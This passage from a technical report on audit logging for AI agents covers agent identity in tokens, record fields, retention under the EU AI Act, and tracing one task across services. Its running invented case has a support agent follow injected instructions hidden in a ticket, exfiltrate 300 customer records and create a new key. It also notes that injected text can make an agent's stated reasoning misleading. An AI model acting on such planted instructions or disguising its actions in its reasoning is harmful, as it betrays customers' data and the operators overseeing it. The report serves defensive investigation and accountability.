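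The 6 July 2026 version of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues was still a proposal by its six authors. The WIMSE working group has since adopted the draft as draft-ietf-wimse-aims, but its content can still change. It also builds on unfinished work, since all seven of the group's own documents were drafts in June, according to IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*.

Opinions differ on how much the framework adds. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of the draft's origin, argues that the necessary standards exist and that the industry has an "assembly gap". According to the IETF (2026) minutes of a meeting on 3 June, Yaron Sheffer, a co-author of other WIMSE documents, supported adoption but thought the draft read like a "shopping list of standards". He wanted it to explain how WIMSE and OAuth fit together, especially for deciding what an agent may do.

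The draft by Kasselman and colleagues names the agent in a different place from the token shown above, which matters for logging. It uses `sub` for the user and `client_id`, the identifier of the registered application, for the agent. That works if every agent has its own registration. McGuinness points out that a platform registers once and runs many instances under the same `client_id`, so every agent session "collapses into one identity" for the service that receives the token. His draft puts the instance in `act` when it is working for somebody else and in the top-level `sub` when it is acting for itself. It also labels the entry as an AI agent, so a reader doesn't mistake an agent in `sub` for a person.

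McGuinness's arrangement is better for the supplier, which has 50 copies of one application. But he is the draft's only author, and no group has adopted it. Anyone who collects logs from several services may find the agent in any of the three fields, and should record which field each service uses.

### Platforms that host many agents

The supplier runs its own agents, but many companies rent them from a platform where any employee can create one, perhaps for a single discussion channel or code repository. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) explains that these agents usually share a credential because the employee who creates an agent typically has no authority to issue credentials for the services it will use. All the company's agents therefore use the one credential that an administrator set up at the start.

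Under Carleton's proposal, the administrator instead configures each outside service once to trust the platform's issuer for that customer. The platform then signs a short statement for every agent that needs access. The service's authorization server checks the signature and returns an access token, even for an agent it has no record of, so nobody has to register the agent or give it a secret. Platforms must use a separate issuer for each customer so that a statement about one company's agent can't be used to access another company's account.

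The agent's identifier in Carleton's sample statement ends in `7f3d9a2e`, a string with no meaning outside the platform. The platform must never change it or give it to another agent. The statement also contains a readable name, "Support Triage Agent", but Carleton forbids using it for attribution because people can edit it. Identifiers are unique only within one issuer, so a log must also record the issuer.

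The sample statement is valid for five minutes. When an agent retires, the platform stops signing statements for it, and its access ends once the last statement and token expire. The outside service receives no signal that the agent has been permanently retired.

Carleton, who works at Anthropic, presents the draft as exploratory and not as his employer's position. Most of its sections are unfinished, including the one on attribution. The signed statement is still a bearer credential. The draft also covers agents that act for themselves but not those that act for a user. It does solve the problem of naming hundreds of agents without hundreds of keys, which the other proposals largely leave to the platform.

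### Agent fields in current products

Some identity and cloud services already record agents separately. Microsoft's identity service, Entra, does so with a property called `agentType`. Its value is `agenticApp` for a blueprint, the template from which a company creates agents, and `agenticAppInstance` for a particular agent. A second property, `blueprintId`, links the agent to its blueprint, so an investigator who finds one misbehaving agent can look up other agents created from the same blueprint. Neither property identifies the task an agent was performing.

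An Entra agent can also have its own user account, in which case its activity appears among the user events. Only the `agentType` value `agentIDuser` marks that activity as an agent's. Programs that read the log through Microsoft's API must send a special request header to receive this value. A monitoring script that omits the header may fail to recognise these agents.

Auth0 writes an `agent_id` into its log when it issues a token to an agent, including when the agent obtains the token on a user's behalf. An investigator could reliably connect such an entry to Priya's exported customer list only if Auth0 and the customer database both recorded the token's serial number.

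On AWS, a program obtains temporary credentials by assuming a role, which is a named set of permissions. Many programs can assume the same role, and CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, has two fields that help tell them apart. The role session name is a label for one set of temporary credentials. In an AWS example, it is "test-2", the name of the machine that made the call. The source identity is meant to show who is behind the session, and nobody can change it once it is set, according to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*.

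The supplier could put the ticket number in the session name and the instance in the source identity, but the caller supplies both values. The security company Red Canary showed this by assuming a role with the source identity "followMe". To make the source identity trustworthy, an administrator has to add a condition to the role's trust policy, such as requiring users to give their own user name. Without one, the source identity is a name the caller declared and can't later change. Red Canary also found that when a program first assumes the role, the event records the source identity in the request and response details, not in the field that describes the caller, so a search of that field alone would miss the start of the session.

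### How fine the identity should be

A log can name an agent's type, build, instance or session. For each level, the table gives the question the supplier still couldn't answer if the log recorded only that level.

| Name in the log | Supplier's value | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Type | support-agent | Which release, and which of 50 copies, made the call |
| Build | support-agent 4.2 | Which of 50 copies made the call |
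| Instance | 17 | Which of about ten tickets an hour it was answering |
| Session | T-5371 | Which other sessions used the same memory files |

The supplier's best option is to give each instance its own identity for other systems to check, and to add the session and build as separate fields. The platform can verify the instance, but it has to rely on the runtime to identify the session. Staff can also cut off one instance without stopping the other 49.

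An identifier shared by several instances removes that option. McGuinness warns against giving one identifier to a whole pool of instances, because the log then appears to identify single agents when it doesn't. The authorization server can check the issuer's signature, but not whether the issuer gave the same identifier to 50 instances.

Names that change too often can also make an agent's actions hard to trace. If the supplier named only sessions, and instance 17 saved the malicious instructions to a memory file, the theft might occur three sessions later under a name with no visible link to the ticket. Some systems derive the agent's name from its cryptographic key. McGuinness's draft forbids this because replacing the key would make the same agent look like a new one and break the audit trail.

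Reusing a name is at least as harmful. If instance 17 crashes and the platform starts a replacement that is also called 17, the log will contain records of two programs under one name. The supplier should add a part that never repeats to each name, such as `17-9c2e`. For as long as it keeps the logs, it should also keep a list of which build and machine each name referred to.

Permanent names can compromise privacy, because every service an agent uses can link all the calls made under one name. If the agent works for one person, its name becomes a lasting pseudonym for that person. McGuinness therefore recommends that an instance last no longer than its task or session. The supplier's support agents serve many customers, so a new name at each restart is probably enough. The case for a new name for each task is much stronger for Priya's assistant, which works only for her.

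## What an audit record should contain and how long to keep it

Once other systems can check which instance is calling, the supplier has to decide what else to log about each call. The invented record below describes the read of customer 2093 at 14:09:40. It assumes the interim arrangement, in which the tool server checks the token from the exchange, calls the order API with K1 and writes the record.

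```
{
  "time": "2026-07-28T14:09:40.212Z",
  "writer": "tool-server-1",
  "source": "10.0.3.17",
  "agent": "spiffe://supplier.example/support-agent/17-9c2e",
  "session": "T-5371",
  "principal": "customer:3058",
  "delegation": ["customer:3058", "support-agent/17-9c2e"],
  "credentials": {
    "presented": {"issuer": "auth.supplier.example", "id": "tx-90486"},
    "used": "K1"
  },
  "action": "customers.read",
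  "target": "/customers/2093",
  "arguments": {"method": "GET", "fields": ["name", "address", "phone"]},
  "decision": {"outcome": "allow", "rule": "scope-only/v3"},
  "approval": null,
  "result": {"status": 200, "bytes": 1840, "body_hmac": "5be1...c7"},
  "versions": {
    "agent": "support-agent 4.2",
    "model": "rented-model-2026-06-11",
    "tool": "order_api 1.8"
  },
  "correlation": "c-7e41d0",
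  "runtime_reported": ["session", "versions.agent", "versions.model"]
}
```

| Field | Investigator's question |
|---|---|
| `time` | When did the call happen? |
| `writer`, `source` | Which machine wrote the entry, and where did the request come from? |
| `agent` | Which running copy made the call? |
| `session` | Which task was it working on? |
| `principal` | On whose authority was it acting? |
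| `delegation` | Through whom did that authority reach the agent? |
| `credentials` | What should staff revoke, and where else has anyone used it? |
| `action` | What kind of operation did the agent request? |
| `target` | Which record or object did the call reach? |
| `arguments` | What exactly did the agent ask for? |
| `decision` | Did a policy check allow the call, and under which rule? |
| `approval` | Did a person approve this call beforehand? |
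| `result` | Did the call succeed, and what came back? |
| `versions` | Which program, model and tool definition produced the call? |
| `correlation` | Which entries in other systems' logs belong to the same task? |

The last field of the record, `runtime_reported`, lists the values that the tool server could not check. These include the session number, because the authorization server only copied it into the token.

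The `credentials` field holds two labels, one for the token the agent presented and one for K1, which the tool server then used. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that services log a token's identifier or a hash of the token, never the token itself. For static keys, an identifier is safer than a hash, because a thief can recover a short or predictable key by hashing likely candidates until one matches.

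Many organisations could not fill in the `principal` field. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The paper describes a call with a valid credential but no traceable human as more dangerous than a call with no credential, because it passes every formal check.

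The `versions` field needs all three values because each can change without the others. The company that rents out the model may replace it while the supplier's program stays at 4.2. A new tool description can also change what the agent does, since the model reads it before choosing a call. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, would add the version of each control around the model, such as an approval step, so that an auditor can compare the running system with its documentation.

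### Policy decisions and approvals

The supplier's policy check allowed the theft, and the investigator can see why from the rule's name, "scope-only/v3". The rule checked the token's scope but never compared customer 3058 with customer 2093. The check worked as written, so the supplier has to rewrite the rule. An investigator can only discover that if the supplier still has the text of version 3, so the supplier should keep old rules for as long as it keeps the records that mention them.

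An audit log should also record refused calls. Surapani and colleagues describe a calendar assistant whose user asks for a summary of the week's meetings. One invitation contains a hidden request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant tries to read the salary from the personnel system and then to send an email, and the policy check refuses both calls. The record includes the rule that matched and the untrusted sources that influenced the request. Because no data left, the company would have no sign of the attack without this record.

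Approvals are harder to record well. Zhao describes an invented firm whose agent may email documents to outsiders only after a person approves the recipient and the attachment. For one email, the agent's log identifies a grant (a permission issued by the authorization server), and the server's log shows that a user approved it three seconds before the agent's entry. For another email, sent to a press address, the agent's log contains only a confirmation from its chat window, and the server has no matching grant. The second email broke the firm's policy even though somebody apparently clicked "yes". Kasselman and colleagues also write in their draft that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

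The `approval` field should contain the grant's identifier, the approver, the time of approval and the approved arguments. It still can't establish what the approver understood. Surapani and colleagues make a similar point about signatures, which can prove that a key holder delegated authority but not that a person intended the particular action that followed.

In the sample record the field is `null` because the supplier requires no approval for reads. Writing `null` is better than leaving the field out. For a third email at Zhao's firm, the agent's log records no grant or correlation identifier, and the server's log for that hour no longer exists. Nobody can tell whether a person approved the email, and Zhao argues that an auditor should call the case undecidable instead of reporting a violation.

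### Three published lists of fields

AU-3, a control in NIST's general catalogue of security controls (SP 800-53), covers the content of audit records. It predates AI agents and applies to any system. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* lists its six items: the type of event, when it occurred, where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any individuals, subjects or objects associated with it. Open Security Architecture's *AU-03 Content of Audit Records* adds guidance on what may satisfy each item, such as a time stamp, an address or a process identifier.

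The table compares AU-3 with the minimum fields in the IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues and with the list that Surapani and colleagues propose. "Assumed" means that Surapani and colleagues include the item in their general description of a tool call but not among the log fields.

| Field | AU-3 | Kasselman and colleagues | Surapani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Yes | Yes | Assumed |
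| Source address | Yes | No | No |
| Agent | As a "subject" | Yes, authenticated | Yes, in the chain |
| Session | No | No | Assumed |
| Principal | As an "individual" | Yes, if there is one | Yes, in the chain |
| Delegation chain | No | No | Yes, as it stood at the call |
| Credential identifier | No | No | Token claims |
| Action | Yes | Yes | Assumed |
| Target | As an "object" | Resource or tool | Assumed |
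| Arguments | No | No | Yes, partly redacted |
| Policy decision | No | Yes | Yes, with the rule |
| Approval | No | No | Yes |
| Result | Yes | No | Yes, the tool's output |
| Model and tool versions | No | No | No |
| Correlation identifier | No | Yes | Provenance links |
| Task or prompt | No | No | Yes |
| Risk state | No | Yes | Risk score |
| Later revocation and its cause | No | Yes | No |

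The supplier's original log, keyed on K1, arguably already satisfies AU-3. Each entry has a time, a source address, an operation, an object and a status, and K1 identifies a "subject" of sorts. A strict auditor might object that K1 stands for 50 instances, but AU-3's wording does not settle whether that is acceptable. A company that reports compliance with AU-3 may therefore be unable to say which agent did what.

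The IETF minimum covers identity and authority much better. Its "risk state" covers facts about the agent's software and surroundings that influenced the decision. However, the minimum doesn't include the result, so a log could satisfy it without showing whether an allowed call succeeded. It also leaves the record format to implementers, as a later IETF draft on evidence of authorization points out, so two companies could both comply and still need extra work to combine their logs.

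Surapani and colleagues' list is the only one of the three that includes the task itself. A separate IETF draft on audit architecture likewise argues that an audit of an agent must link intent, delegation, authorization and execution. Recording all of this takes more resources, and Surapani and colleagues say that provenance links, which connect an action to the data that influenced it, take the most to record and search. They mention selective capture as one remedy, where the system records full links for high-risk actions and a summary for the rest.

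### Arguments that set an action's effect

Zhao's main criticism of the IETF minimum is that it requires the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. Under that minimum, the supplier's tool server could write these two entries for instance 17:

```
14:03:11  agent=support-agent/17-9c2e  subject=customer:3058
          tool=order_api  action=GET  decision=allow  corr=c-7e41d0
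14:09:40  agent=support-agent/17-9c2e  subject=customer:3058
          tool=order_api  action=GET  decision=allow  corr=c-7e41d0
```

The two entries leave out the risk state, which would be the same in both. They differ only in the time, although the first call looked up an order and the second read an unrelated customer's record. The supplier could see that instance 17 made an unusual number of calls, but it could not list the 300 customers whose records the agent read.

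The draft's wording, "resource or tool being accessed", allows a developer to log either one. Logging the resource as `/customers/2093` preserves the crucial customer number, while logging only the tool loses it. This loss matters most for broad tools such as `order_api`, whose names reveal little about the call.

Sometimes a record needs the call's arguments as well as the resource. When instance 17 created K2, the resource was `/keys`. The arguments would show what permissions the agent requested for the new key and whether it set an expiry date. If the agent had an email tool, an entry containing only "send, allowed" would look the same whether the agent replied to customer 3058 or emailed K2 to an outsider.

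Zhao proposes adding these arguments to the IETF minimum and notes that OWASP, in its list of agent risks, already asks developers to log them. The criticism seems right. Developers can go through each tool's arguments, and the record should include any whose value affects who receives something, what changes or how much data leaves.

### Full content, hashes and redaction

At the supplier, it would be dangerous for a developer to avoid these choices by logging every request and reply in full. The log would contain K2's secret string, which the order API returned when instance 17 created the key, and a second copy of all 300 stolen customer records. The companion report to the *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's warning that logs become targets because they may hold sensitive tool parameters and users' input.

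A hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, is often enough and carries less risk. At Zhao's firm, the mail gateway computes a hash of every attachment it delivers. If this matches the hashes in the agent's log and the approval, an auditor knows that the person approved the file that went out, even though none of the logs contains the file. But nobody can turn a hash back into a document, so if the firm has deleted every copy of the attachment, the auditor cannot find out what was in it.

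Hashes also protect short or predictable values poorly. A computer can hash all ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers and look for a match. A keyed hash, or HMAC, mixes in a key and prevents this as long as the key stays secret. The sample record uses one for the body of the reply. However, only systems with the same key can compare their results.

Redaction, the usual method for arguments, removes or masks sensitive values before the log is written to disk. Listing the fields that each tool may log is safer than listing the secrets to remove, because a list of secrets will miss any that nobody thought of. The supplier would struggle to write either list for `order_api`. If it had replaced that tool with narrower ones, such as one that only reads a customer record, the list for each would be short, and the agent would have had no tool that could create K2.

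Redaction can also remove too much. A rule that masked every customer number would protect privacy but make the theft impossible to investigate. The record should keep the customer number but can omit the name, address and phone number, which authorised staff can look up in the customer database.

Some content, in particular the text of the ticket, is worth keeping despite the risk. Surapani and colleagues suggest encrypting selected fields, limiting access by purpose and managing retention. The supplier could put such text in a separate encrypted store that few people can open, and keep only the text's location and a keyed hash of it in the main record. The supplier could then delete the text earlier without damaging the main record.

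### Prompts and stated reasoning

The sample record doesn't explain why instance 17 read customer 2093's record. To find out, an investigator needs the prompt, meaning the full list of messages the runtime sent to the model. It would show that the hidden instructions reached the model before the first unrelated read, and whether they came from the ticket, a memory file or a tool's reply.

Bengio and colleagues advise developers to log reasoning traces as well. These may include how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved affected its decisions. Such a trace can save an investigator a lot of time by showing where to look first, for example if instance 17 wrote "the ticket asks me to collect all customer records" at 14:04.

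That sentence would still not prove that the ticket caused the theft. The same model generates the stated reasoning, so the hidden instructions can influence it as easily as they influence the tool calls. For example, the ticket could have included an instruction to describe each read as "checking for duplicate accounts". The model might also leave out the consideration that mattered. Some model providers return only a summary of the reasoning, which adds another step between the trace and whatever produced the call.

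The prompt is better evidence because the runtime assembled it and the model did not write most of it. But it shows only that the instructions were present before the reads. A more direct test is to rerun the session without the suspicious passage and see whether the reads stop. Because a model's replies vary, the investigator would have to run the session several times with the passage and several times without it. The investigator would also need the exact prompt, the model version and the tool descriptions. If the provider has withdrawn that model version, the test is impossible.

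### Storage

The sample record takes up about 1 kB. Allowing 2 kB leaves room for longer delegation chains and arguments. If all 50 instances make 200 calls an hour around the clock, the supplier produces 240,000 records a day, or 480 MB. Before compression, that comes to about 88 GB in six months and 175 GB in a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. If the runtime, the tool server and the order API each write a record of this size for each call, the yearly total is still only about 525 GB.

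Prompts take up more space, how much depending on how the developer stores them. An instance that handles ten tickets an hour makes about 20 calls per ticket. Suppose each call adds 3 kB to the list of messages. The final list is 60 kB long, but the runtime sends the whole list to the model with each call, so a log of every full prompt would hold 630 kB per ticket. At 12,000 tickets a day, that log would grow by 7.6 GB a day, compared with 720 MB if it stored each new message only once.

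With the second method, if the runtime condenses a long history, the log must include the condensed version and record when the runtime began using it. Otherwise, an investigator will reconstruct a prompt that the model never received.

Disk space is therefore a weak reason for deleting the supplier's records early. The law and the privacy of its customers matter more.

### Legal minimums

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum retention period only for logs from systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 12 names required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Those fields include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result.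 Developers of all other high-risk systems have to decide what to record.

Two further articles set how long logs must be kept. Article 19 applies to providers, the companies that develop a system, or have it developed, and then market it or put it into service under their own name. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, they must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system. Other laws, especially data protection law, may require a different period in both cases. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires of them.

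None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A system already in use by the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

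The supplier's support agents are probably not high-risk, since they answer questions about orders for machine parts, but an agent that ranks job applicants probably would be. Surapani and colleagues point out that a system in a listed field such as employment may still not be high-risk, because the Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow procedural tasks. The Act never exempts a listed system that profiles people.

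Developers who want more detail than Article 12 provides will have to wait for technical standards. According to Zhao, the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a final draft in September 2026, and its European counterpart was awaiting approval.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk. Its data minimisation principle limits personal data to what the purpose requires, and a related principle limits how long an organisation may keep the data, but neither sets a specific period. Surapani and colleagues add that the GDPR does not specify how much of a delegation chain an organisation needs to keep to account for an autonomous system.

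The supplier therefore has to justify each field and retention period itself. It has a good case for logging the customer number, because without it the supplier could not tell which people a theft affected. Staff can also search for that number when a customer asks what data the supplier holds about them. Keeping every customer's phone number in the log for years would be much harder to defend.

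### How long to keep the records

Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough for an investigation. The thief in the Drift case first got into Salesloft's GitHub account in March 2025, and the stolen tokens worked until 20 August. If the access began on 1 March and Salesloft had kept logs for exactly six months, the first entries would have disappeared on 1 September, 12 days after the tokens stopped working. The case shows that an attack can begin months before its victims have any reason to look, though a single theft doesn't show how long intrusions usually go unnoticed.

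Memory files can add to the delay. If instance 17 had not followed the saved instructions until October, the investigator would still need the July session to find out where they came from.

A year is a reasonable starting point for the supplier's main records, which are small and contain customer numbers but no contact details. The supplier could keep the encrypted prompts for less time, perhaps three months, because customers write all kinds of personal information in tickets. After that, an investigator could still establish what an agent did but might not be able to find out why. If the original ticket is still in the support system, the keyed hash in the main record would show whether anybody had changed it. As soon as staff suspect an intrusion, they should suspend deletion of every log that might be relevant.

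A written policy does not guarantee that the records exist. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that these cover their AI systems and that someone knows how to retrieve the logs. The supplier could check by asking a member of staff to produce all the records from a session eleven months ago.

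## Following one task across tools, sub-agents and organisations

An audit record describes one call on one machine, but a task often involves several machines, some of them outside the organisation. Surapani and colleagues point out that the actor choosing an action, the user who requested the task, the runtime holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be different. An investigator then has to join several logs.

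Suppose the supplier adds a second tool server, for deliveries. Its one tool, `parcel`, looks up parcels and changes their delivery addresses through the API of a separate company, the carrier. The server uses C1, the supplier's only key there. On the morning of 28 July, two tickets lead to calls about parcel 61407. Customer 5316, who is waiting for it, asks when it will arrive. Customer 6650 wants to redirect a different parcel but mistypes its number. The three logs contain these entries:

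```
agent runtime  11:20:14.1  instance=12  session=T-4052  customer=5316  parcel=61407
agent runtime  11:20:16.1  instance=36  session=T-4047  customer=6650  parcel=61407
tool server    11:20:14.2  client=support-agent/4.2  parcel=61407
tool server    11:20:16.2  client=support-agent/4.2  parcel=61407
carrier API    11:20:12.4  key=C1  GET /parcels/61407          200
carrier API    11:20:14.4  key=C1  PUT /parcels/61407/address  200
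```

The parcel goes to the wrong address and customer 5316 complains. The carrier can confirm only that somebody used C1 to change the address (the `PUT` entry). The tool server's log records the agent type, and neither of the supplier's logs shows which call changed the address.

### Joining the logs by time

An investigator might start from the address change at 11:20:14.4 and look for the nearest earlier call. The tool server logged one at 11:20:14.2 and the runtime logged one at 11:20:14.1, in session T-4052. The delays look normal, so the investigator tells customer 5316 that she requested the change herself.

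This is wrong because the carrier's clock is two seconds slow. The change happened at 11:20:16.4 by the supplier's clocks, and it belongs to session T-4047. The carrier's other entry is a clue to the slow clock, since it records a lookup at 11:20:12.4, almost two seconds before either agent called the tool.

The investigator can measure the clock error using calls with only one possible match, such as lookups of parcels that a single session handled. The carrier's entries for those calls would be about 1.8 seconds earlier than the tool server's, which is two seconds of clock error less 0.2 seconds of travel time. The measurement should come from around the same time as the disputed call, since clocks drift and administrators correct them. Even then, the investigator can't distinguish two calls that are closer together than the remaining uncertainty.

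Logging the arguments would have settled this case, because only one session requested a change. It would not separate two identical requests.

### Correlation identifiers and trace context

A correlation identifier avoids the need to match times. The runtime creates a value for the task, and each system logs it and passes it on. The usual format is Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which adds a value called `traceparent` to each request. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) gives this example:

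```
00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The first two digits give the format's version. The next 32 are the trace ID, which stays the same along the chain. The following 16 are the parent ID, which identifies the caller's step and changes with each call. The final digits are flags, and `01` means the caller may have recorded the trace.

In OpenTelemetry, a span is the record of one step. The conventions for AI agents include `invoke_agent` spans for an agent's run and `execute_tool` spans for a tool call, with fields for the agent, the conversation and the tool. Both ends of a call can write a span. Kludex (2026) proposed that an MCP developer kit record one span for sending a tool call and another for handling it, but the kit would record neither until a developer configured OpenTelemetry.

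Suppose all three systems log these values, shortened here:

```
agent runtime  11:20:14.1  trace=51d8  span=a4  session=T-4052
agent runtime  11:20:16.1  trace=e07c  span=a9  session=T-4047
tool server    11:20:14.2  trace=51d8  span=b3  parent=a4
tool server    11:20:16.2  trace=e07c  span=b7  parent=a9
carrier API    11:20:12.4  trace=51d8  parent=b3  GET /parcels/61407
carrier API    11:20:14.4  trace=e07c  parent=b7  PUT /parcels/61407/address
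```

The address change has parent `b7`, which is the tool server's second call. That call has parent `a9`, which belongs to session T-4047. With these links, the carrier's slow clock no longer matters. The investigator needs the parent IDs as well as the trace ID, because a session like instance 17's can make hundreds of calls under one trace ID.

Traces can break where one program leaves a message in a queue for another. AWS recommends sending a separate correlation ID with the message, which preserves the link even if the tracing system starts a new trace on the other side. Many tracing systems also keep only a sample of traces to save space. A sample is enough to find a slow service, but an audit log has to include every call.

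A trace ID is weak evidence because nobody signs it. Any program that handles the request can remove it or substitute one from another task. If an intruder on instance 36's machine copied trace ID `51d8`, the tool server and the carrier would log the intruder's calls as part of session T-4052. Forgery is rarely a concern in debugging, but an investigator who finds the same trace ID in two entries should confirm that they belong together using something the caller couldn't choose.

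Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability* is a proposal for Kubernetes (a system that runs programs across many machines). It would send the user's and agent's identifiers in W3C Baggage, a companion format for named values, and use them for decisions such as authorization. Baggage is also unsigned, so a service that relied on it would have to trust every program able to set it.

### Transaction tokens

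*Transaction Tokens*, an IETF draft (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), describes a short-lived signed token that records who started a request and what it is for. Every system in the chain passes the token on unchanged. In each trust domain, one logical service issues the tokens.

Suppose the delivery server looks up each parcel in the order API before it calls the carrier. For customer 6650's request, the process would be:

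1. The runtime authenticates itself to the token service. It sends the customer's login token, the purpose of the call and details such as the parcel number.
2. The service validates the login token and decides whether this runtime may have the token it requests. The new token's scope cannot exceed that of the login token.
3. The service signs the transaction token and returns it.
4. The runtime calls the delivery server with the token in a `Txn-Token` header.
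5. The delivery server checks the signature, trust domain and expiry time. It then calls the order API with the identical token.
6. The order API makes the same checks, decides whether to allow the request and logs the token's identifier.

The token might contain:

```
{
  "aud": "supplier.example",
  "iat": 1785237616,
  "exp": 1785237676,
  "txn": "7c02e5d1",
  "sub": "customer:6650",
  "scope": "parcels.redirect",
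  "req_wl": "spiffe://supplier.example/support-agent/36-b41f",
  "tctx": { "session": "T-4047", "parcel": "61407" },
  "rctx": { "channel": "support-portal" }
}
```

The `txn` field identifies the transaction, and `req_wl` names the workload that requested the token. `tctx` holds details that must stay the same throughout the chain, while `rctx` describes the circumstances of the request. The order API could compare customer 6650 with the parcel's owner, customer 5316, and refuse the change.

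With ordinary token exchange, the tool server becomes the current actor when it obtains its own token. A transaction token still names the original requester at the last step, but it doesn't list the systems in between. The draft also forbids using it to authenticate the caller, so the order API has to authenticate the delivery server separately and log both identities.

In the draft's basic flow, the system that receives the outside request obtains the token. If the supplier's web gateway did this, `req_wl` would name the gateway, not the agent. A separate IETF draft, *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), adds an `actor` field for the agent and a `principal` field for the person or system that initiated its action.

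A token's signature is only as reliable as the checks the token service makes before signing. Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow a requester without a login token to submit an unsigned JSON object that it wrote itself. The service could then issue a validly signed token naming a customer whose identity nobody verified, so it should log which kind of evidence it accepted.

Someone who copies a transaction token can also reuse it until it expires, so the draft limits its lifetime to minutes or less. A service can reject a `txn` value it has already received, but this may not work if several copies of the service don't share memory. With that check, the supplier's agents would need a new token for each call, or about three a second at 10,000 calls an hour. The draft also allows services to log the token's contents after removing the signature.

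The carrier belongs to another trust domain, so it must not accept the supplier's transaction token. For such calls, Tulshibagwale and colleagues recommend a separate OAuth draft on passing identity and authorization across domains, which the carrier would also have to support.

### A common structure for the records

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. To find out which agent was at fault, the user needs to be able to link records from three organisations.

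In their design, each participant records its own part. An audit context travels with each request and contains a trace ID, the previous event, the actor and the party it acts for. There are four types of record, shown here with an invented sub-agent that handles address changes:

| Record | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Requests, replies and approvals | Customer 6650 asks to redirect a parcel |
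| Authorization transition | Permissions before and after a change, and its cause | An approval adds permission to redirect it |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, and its limits | Instance 36 lets address agent 210 redirect one parcel |
| Action | A call, recorded where it took effect | The delivery server changes the address |

Every record in the draft's examples has its own ID and its parent's. An investigator can follow the parent IDs back from the address change, through the sub-agent, to the customer's request without comparing timestamps. The sequence of authorization records also shows what the agent had permission to do at any point.

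W3C Trace Context could serve as a basis, but Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that it needs extending to cover identity, delegation and authorization. They suggest new web headers such as `Audit-Parent-ID` and `Audit-On-Behalf-Of`. The signed chain of actors would stay in the access token, and the audit context would carry a simpler list. The draft leaves the method for reconciling the two to future work.

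The agent's records can be checked against the services' own, so the architecture does not rely on the agent's honesty. Two further safeguards are optional: attestation, which provides evidence about the software that produced a record, and an independent transparency log, which shows that the record existed when its author registered it. The draft is less clear about whether the auditing service must be independent. It states that accountability requires an auditing service separate from the agent, but it also allows each agent's operator to run its own record store and exchange records with the other side. The second arrangement would be simpler for the supplier and the carrier, but each would have to trust the other more.

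The version of 7 September 2026 is a proposal by two people. Its field names are placeholders, and many of its specifications are still to be written. Developers can copy its record types and parent links now, but they can't expect another company's software to interpret them.

### Audit support in MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) now reserves `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` in the metadata of each request. According to the proposal for this change, some developer kits already used these names, and reserving them was meant to stop others from choosing incompatible ones. The protocol doesn't require clients to send them. MCP's *Server Context*, the documentation for the Ruby kit, states that the kit passes the values through unchanged but leaves the developer to connect them to a tracing system. None of the reserved fields identifies the agent instance, the session or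 the person who made the request.

The July 2026 release also requires the method and tool name in HTTP headers, so a gateway between the runtime and the tool server can log every tool call without reading the message body. Model Context Protocol has added support for copying tool parameters into headers, so the supplier could put the parcel number there too.

MCP's request IDs are poor audit identifiers. A client may reuse an ID after receiving the response to the earlier request. If a connection breaks, the client must send the request again under a new ID, so one intended address change could appear twice in the server's log. The runtime should give both attempts the same correlation identifier.

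The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for communication between agents from different developers. Version 1.0.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives each task an ID and can group related tasks under a context ID. A client can list the tasks it has permission to see. But a remote agent may answer a simple request with a message instead of a task, which leaves no task ID to log. The specification recommends audit trails for sensitive operations but doesn't define their contents. *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* recommends distributed tracing.

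Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an optional extension with a `ResponseTrace`, in which an agent lists its calls to tools and other agents. If those agents also support the extension, their traces can appear inside the first agent's trace. This could show the supplier what happened after the task reached the carrier, but only as the carrier's agents reported it.

Schifter (2026) reports in *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that A2A carries neither the identity of the person asking nor enough provenance for a second person to check the answer. Schifter's company, the cloud data platform Eon, would still choose A2A. Developers can add the missing identity. For example, the software company Solace uses task IDs and a chain of signed tokens in its own version, according to its *Agent-to-Agent Protocol*. For now, both protocols help connect records but leave most of the evidence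 about authority to other systems.

### When the other organisation shares nothing

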